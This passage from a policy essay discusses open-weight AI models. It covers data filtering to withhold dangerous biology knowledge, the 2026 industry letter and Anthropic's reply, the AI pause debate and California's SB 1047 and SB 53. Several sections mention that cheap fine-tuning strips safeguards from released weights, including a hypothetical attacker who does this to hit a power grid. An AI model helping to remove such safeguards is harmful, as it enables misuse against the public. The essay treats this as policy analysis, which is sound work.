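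Marks endorsed his own proposal only about 50 per cent. He worried that evaluators would miss some harms, and that a released model might become dangerous when combined with a later closed one. He set no deadline for the defences, and one commenter predicted that the plan would amount to a ban, since nobody could show that a general-purpose model enabled no new harms. A Twitter thread from July 2024 proposed a version with a fixed delay, to avoid red tape, which would apply only if open models looked likely to catch up with closed ones.

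Open models have since come closer to closed ones. In 2023 Marks judged Llama 2 slightly worse than GPT-3.5, a closed model that was then 20 months old, and the 2024 thread described a lag of one or two years as normal. Alexander's estimate is shorter, at six months, though he sees no recent narrowing. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says that distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs, can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the best American models. These comparisons are rough, but they suggest that defenders have less time than Marks had in mind. A few months may be enough to fix software, but vaccines and other protection against a new virus take much longer.

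Filtering dangerous material out of the training data may suit biology better. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance*, a study by researchers from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere. Belrose was not among them. The team trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, removing text about dangerous biology from the data for some of them. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text, more than ten times what earlier safeguards added after training had withstood. The team saw no loss in unrelated abilities. But the models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt or through a search tool.

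Jeff Kaufman, a critic, shares the supporters' worry about concentrated power. In *Public Weights?*, he thinks a world where people can use language models only through a few cautious organisations would be a massive loss, but he sees no way to avoid it while safeguards are trivial to remove. Filtering partly answers him because it makes one safeguard harder to remove, at least in a small model.

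One commenter on *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* argued that filtering out biology would drive few customers away from small models, which often specialise in mathematics or coding. Hacking would probably be harder to filter out, because it draws on the programming skills that those customers want.

### The July 2026 letter and Anthropic's reply

In July 2026, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 brought the dispute to Washington by approaching the performance of the best American models. On 22 July, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open weights. Microsoft's industry letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), followed two days later. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counts 235 signatories and notes that OpenAI joined late.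 EleutherAI signed as an organisation, so its signature does not show what Belrose thinks of the letter.

The signatories argue that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure and leaves critical technology with a handful of providers. They concede that developers lose control of released weights, but argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable strength. They also ask policymakers to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, which suggests they do not expect releasing weights alone to spread power.

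Amodei replied for Anthropic three days later. He denied ever advocating a ban on open weights and agreed that they widen access and strengthen competition. He also thought that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. But he rejected the assumption that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He feared that a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while the defence would take years even in the best case. The signatories' argument that broad access helps defenders is mainly about cybersecurity, so both sides could be right about their own examples.

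Critics of Anthropic saw a commercial motive. The Next Web quoted one who thought open weights compete with the company's "corporate economic strategy". Many signatories also have commercial interests, since they sell the chips and cloud services that open models run on. Anthropic's alternative, Project Glasswing, gives vetted organisations early access to its cyber models, but not the weights, so that they can fix security flaws. This helps defenders but lets one company choose who gets access, which is the kind of power that supporters of open weights want to break up.

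Amodei wants mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The signatories prefer protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", which may appear only after a model's weights are released. On this point, Belrose's 2023 comment is closer to Amodei's position, because she supported regulation based on tests for dangerous capabilities. Neither her comment nor his reply specifies what test result should keep a model's weights private.

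## The AI pause and California's SB 1047

Belrose argued against an AI pause, a government-imposed halt to training models more capable than existing ones, but she supported tests for dangerous capabilities in the same discussion. In September 2023, a pause would have meant stopping at about the level of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Thousands of people had signed an open letter asking companies to pause for six months, but Scott Alexander writes in *Pause For Thought*, his summary of the debate, that its organisers could not find anyone to defend that proposal. Most participants argued about longer halts.

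### How a pause could backfire

Belrose thinks alignment research depends on feedback. Researchers try a method on a model, see what goes wrong and correct it. During a pause they could do this only with GPT-4 or weaker models. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, she argues, researchers had no general-purpose system to study and produced mostly theory, some of which still misleads people.

Commenters replied that GPT-4 alone could supply material for hundreds of doctoral theses, and that capabilities would stop advancing too, so safety research would not fall behind. Belrose answered that she expected research to become considerably worse, though not to return to pure theory. Her work suggests the loss would be gradual. Her team developed LEACE on models much weaker than GPT-4, but some patterns in Pythia appeared only in the larger models, so a long pause would leave researchers unaware of any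 that appear only in still larger models.

She worries more about what happens when a pause ends. Most proposals would stop companies from training larger models but would not stop engineers from designing better chips. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, she assumes that the computing power a dollar buys keeps doubling every 2.5 years, as it did between 2006 and 2021. After t years, chips are better by a factor of

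2^(t/2.5)

If the amount of computation a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, it grows by a factor of 2^4, or 16, in ten years and 2^8, or 256, in twenty. If governments lifted a ten-year pause in a single day, a company could train a model with 16 times as much computation for the same money as before the pause. Researchers would face a model far beyond any they had tested. People in the debate called this a hardware overhang.

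The size of the overhang depends heavily on the length of the pause. The same formula gives a factor of 1.15 after six months and 1.74 after two years, so the overhang is a weak argument against a short pause. Belrose also argues that capabilities follow a power law in computing power, with sharply diminishing returns, which makes the overhang smaller than these factors imply. For example, if a model's error fell in proportion to C^(−0.05), where C is the computation used in training, 16 times the computation would reduce the error by 13 per cent and 256 times by 24 per cent. Even so, small reductions in error can bring useful new abilities, and after a ten-year pause a decade of these reductions would arrive at once.

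Governments could lift a ten-year pause gradually, over five years. By the end, chips would be 64 (2^6) times better than when the pause began, so the computing power available to developers would double every 10 months during those five years, instead of every 30. That is much safer than an overnight jump, but Belrose is right that it is still faster than progress without a pause. She also doubts that politicians would keep to a careful schedule once other countries began to catch up.

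One commenter proposed controlling the hardware. A few companies make most of the chips, and governments could require them to build in ways to detect and stop very large training runs. Belrose thinks chip development is politically hard to restrict because chips have many other uses. Controls on training would also leave the overhang in place, since better chips would keep accumulating. The commenter replied that the pause should last until the world agreed that AI was safe.

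Another commenter preferred a high limit on training compute. If powerful AI would take 10^30 operations to train, a limit of 10^28 would delay it while better algorithms gradually closed the gap. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train. The commenter admitted that nobody knows the right limit.

Belrose's third objection is that AI development would move to places where developers are less careful. She argues that illegal laboratories would rent computers abroad, the least cautious researchers would join foreign laboratories, perhaps remotely, and governments outside the agreement would invest more. Alexander describes a "surgical" pause meant to avoid this. If a country's rivals are two years behind, it can pause for almost two years and stay ahead. Alexander thinks open-weight models trail closed ones by six months. If China trails the United States by about as much, a surgical pause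 would have to be very short.

### The risk of tyranny

This argument applies to a pause that some countries don't join. Belrose also opposes a pause that every country joins, because she thinks the global government needed to enforce it could become a permanent tyranny. She calls her opposition "disjunctive", meaning that either argument would be enough on its own.

The hardware figures help explain her fear. A forbidden training run that costs $100 million when the pause begins would cost $6.25 million after ten years and about $390,000 after twenty. Inspectors could begin with a few large data centres but would eventually have to watch ordinary businesses. Better algorithms would lower the cost further. Alexander imagines regulators having to restrict laptops in the end. He also reports an argument by Matthew Barnett, another participant, that temporary bans can become permanent, as the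 moratorium on above-ground nuclear tests did.

David Manheim, who favoured international regulation, replied that treaties had limited the spread of nuclear weapons and banned chemicals that destroy the ozone layer without producing a world government. He wanted governments to begin monitoring and regulating AI at once, as steps towards a treaty, and accused Belrose of attacking a cruder proposal. Belrose answered that he could not assume the treaty would follow. She expected its supporters either to go ahead with too few countries or to give up.

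Belrose put the chance of tyranny at roughly 30 to 40 per cent if efforts to enforce a global pause succeeded, and the chance of alignment failure at 1 to 2 per cent. On those figures, even a pause that removed all the risk from misaligned AI would add a risk of tyranny at least fifteen times as large.

Alexander, by contrast, put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20 per cent and thought it "silly to worry about world dictatorships here", arguing that treaties usually fail because countries don't sign them or because they don't work. Belrose accepted that an ordinary treaty with inspections might be enough, but thought it unlikely. She didn't explain her estimate of 30 to 40 per cent, though her case against a global pause depends on it far more than on the hardware calculation.

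In the comments she conceded that slowing AI down in general is "a more reasonable position" than a moratorium and harder to argue against. She could therefore oppose a pause without opposing every law that might delay a model. A few months later, California's legislature took up such a bill.

### What SB 1047 required

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. The legislature amended it several times, last on 22 August according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts*. Much of the public argument was about provisions that had already changed, so it helps to compare the first text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), with the last, its *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024).

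| | February 2024 | Final text, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Covered model | More than 10^26 training operations, or similar performance | More than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing costs |
| Standard for release | Developer can reasonably exclude hazardous capabilities, or has safeguards against critical harm | Developer takes reasonable care, and no unreasonable risk of critical harm remains |
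| Fine-tuned copy | Always a derivative of the original | A new covered model if the fine-tuning takes at least 3 × 10^25 operations and costs more than $10 million |
| Full shutdown | All copies and derivatives in "a person's" possession | Training, and copies and derivatives that the developer controls |
| Developer's declaration | Certificate under penalty of perjury | Signed statement of compliance |

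The final thresholds were high enough to exclude Llama 3.1 405B, the most powerful open-weight model of mid-2024, which Meta reported training with 3.8 × 10^25 operations. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the threshold for operations, but not the $100 million threshold for training cost, which would have risen only with inflation. As computing became cheaper, a model of the same size could have fallen below the cost threshold and no longer been covered.

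"Critical harm" meant mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. It also covered comparable damage from an AI acting with little human supervision in ways that would be serious crimes if a person did them, and other harms of similar gravity. The final text excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, which brought the legal test close to marginal risk.

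Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down. Before release, the developer would have had to test the model and take reasonable care to prevent critical harm. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year. The February version would also have prohibited developers from beginning training if an unreasonable risk remained. This was the closest the bill came to a pause, but the final text omitted it.

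### Who answers for a stranger's fine-tuning

Suppose a developer spends $150 million on computing to train a covered model and publishes the weights. A stranger downloads them, spends $200,000 on fine-tuning that removes the safeguards, and uses the model to attack a power grid, causing $600 million in damage.

Under the February version, the stranger's copy is a derivative, and the original developer must guard against harm from derivatives. The developer may have certified that it could reasonably exclude hazardous capabilities, including any that experts could bring out by fine-tuning, but the certificate does not protect it if it overlooked a foreseeable risk. Without a certificate, it needs reasonable safeguards to stop people from using derivatives to cause critical harm. Nobody has a reliable way to do that once people can download the weights, so the developer would probably be liable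 for the attack.

Under the final version, the developer is liable only if it failed to take reasonable care or released the model despite an unreasonable risk. A court would consider how well the developer had tested the model and how its precautions compared with those of similar developers. Careful testing of fine-tuned versions would give it a good defence even though the attack happened. If it had broken the law, the attorney general could seek damages and a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the computing cost, or $15 million here. The stranger could still be prosecuted or sued under ordinary law.

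If the stranger spends $40 million on 4 × 10^25 operations, then under the final text the stranger becomes the developer of a new covered model, with all the duties that follow. This relieves the original developer of most of its responsibility, but only when someone fine-tunes at this scale. Removing safeguards costs very little, so in the most likely kind of misuse the original developer would still have had to defend its decision to release the model.

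Read literally, the final definition of a derivative includes fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which excludes the stranger's cheap copy. The June version had no such condition, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), so the exclusion looks like a drafting mistake. The exclusion might not have helped the developer much, because the rules on release also covered harm that the original model "materially enabled".

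The California Senate Judiciary Committee noted that the law already makes people responsible for injuries caused by a lack of ordinary care. SB 1047 would have added specific duties and let the attorney general act on an imminent threat, before anyone was hurt.

### Objections and amendments

Belrose's view of SB 1047 is unknown. Her essay and comments predate the bill, and web searches turn up no later statement by her about it, though she may have posted one on X. The bill combined tests with liability, and she could have supported it because she had backed capability tests and one narrow form of liability. But she had also favoured publishing weights, which could have led her to oppose it.

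Her employer, EleutherAI, joined Mozilla and Hugging Face in writing to Wiener on 8 August 2024 that the bill needed significant changes to avoid harming open-source developers (Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face, 2024). They welcomed its plan for a public computing cluster but found "reasonable assurance", the standard at that stage, too vague. They argued that developers could not honestly certify what strangers would do with a general-purpose tool, just as the maker of a word processor cannot promise that nobody will use it to write a ransom note. They also worried that a new state body, the Frontier Model Division, would have too much freedom to decide which models to cover.

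The August amendments replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" and removed the Frontier Model Division, though a board and an existing agency kept the power to update the computing thresholds. The comparison to a word processor used to write a ransom note was weaker than it sounds, because a ransom note is not a critical harm. But the amendments did not address the underlying complaint that a developer must anticipate what others will do with its model. Mozilla's *Statement on SB 1047* (2024), issued after the bill passed, still warned of serious harm to open source.

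Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University objected to the shutdown duty, arguing that few people would build on a model that its developer might have to switch off (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). The final text largely resolved her objection, since it did not require developers to shut down copies they did not control. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had already assured open-source users that downloaded models would contain no "immutable kill switch". A company that rented enough computing power to train a covered model could still have faced a shutdown, because the bill required the cluster's operator to be able to cut off the company's access.

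Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, defended the bill in *In Support of SB 1047*. He pointed out that the $100 million threshold spared start-ups, and that people could make the slippery-slope objection to any AI law. His first point holds for start-ups that train models, but is less reassuring for those that build on other companies' weights. If Meta had decided that releasing its next large model was too legally risky, those start-ups could not have built on it.

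Zvi Mowshowitz, the newsletter writer, collected the objections to the bill in *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047*. He accepted some and proposed changes to the bill, and he attributed others to misreading. But he saw a real conflict between the bill and people who want to train highly capable future models and release their weights freely. Dean Ball, a critic of the bill, saw the same conflict. He argued in *SB 1047 is Amended* that the liability rules would make open-source AI "challenging, if not impossible" for future frontier models.

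They disagreed about how much to trust the courts and regulators. In the comments on Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047*, one reader expected California's supreme court to interpret "critical harm" however was politically convenient. Mowshowitz was willing to bet that the court would follow the text. A developer's lawyers could advise against a release without settling that question, because the developer could not undo the release if the courts proved strict.

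Other critics wanted the state to regulate uses of AI instead. *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* attacked what its author called the bill's "fundamental mistake" and recommended measures such as outlawing non-consensual deepfake pornography. Rules on uses work well against identifiable companies but do little against an anonymous attacker with a downloaded model, since the model's release is then the last point at which anyone can intervene.

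*A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*, published in July 2024, called SB 1047 overkill if large models pose no existential risk. But someone as optimistic as Belrose about controlling AI could still want to prevent harms far short of extinction, such as a $500 million cyberattack.

### The veto and later rules

The Assembly passed the final bill by 48 votes to 16, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill targeted models by size and cost, although smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. The open-source groups' main complaint was different. A law that addressed Newsom's objection could cover small models that SB 1047 did not. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, published by his office,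 Senator Scott Wiener called the veto a setback for oversight of "massive corporations".

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which relies mainly on disclosure. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report on each new frontier model when they deploy it. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state. The law defines deployment to include letting others modify or copy a model, which covers publishing its weights.

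SB 53 meets most of the open-source objections to SB 1047. It has no shutdown requirement, does not ban the release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk, and does not make developers guard against every harmful derivative. Its revenue threshold exempts non-profit groups such as EleutherAI from the heaviest duties. But it lacks what SB 1047's defenders most wanted, since a company can disclose a serious risk, publish the weights anyway and comply with the law.

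Open-weight developers may also face obligations under other kinds of law. In August 2026 California's legislature was considering SB 1000, a bill on labelling AI-generated content. *SB 1000 everyone is a covered provider now* warned that the bill would affect anyone who publishes model weights or hosts someone else's. Like other safeguards, labelling is hard to enforce on a downloaded model because users can change the software that adds the label.

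In the 2026 federal debate, Amodei proposed mandatory tests before release, which would bring back the part of SB 1047 that SB 53 left out. His proposal would meet Newsom's objection if it selected models by capability instead of cost, but it would not meet EleutherAI's, because a test of an open-weight model must still account for what strangers could do to it by fine-tuning. Acting on demonstrated harms, as the industry letter prefers, avoids that problem, but regulators would then act after people had downloaded the weights.
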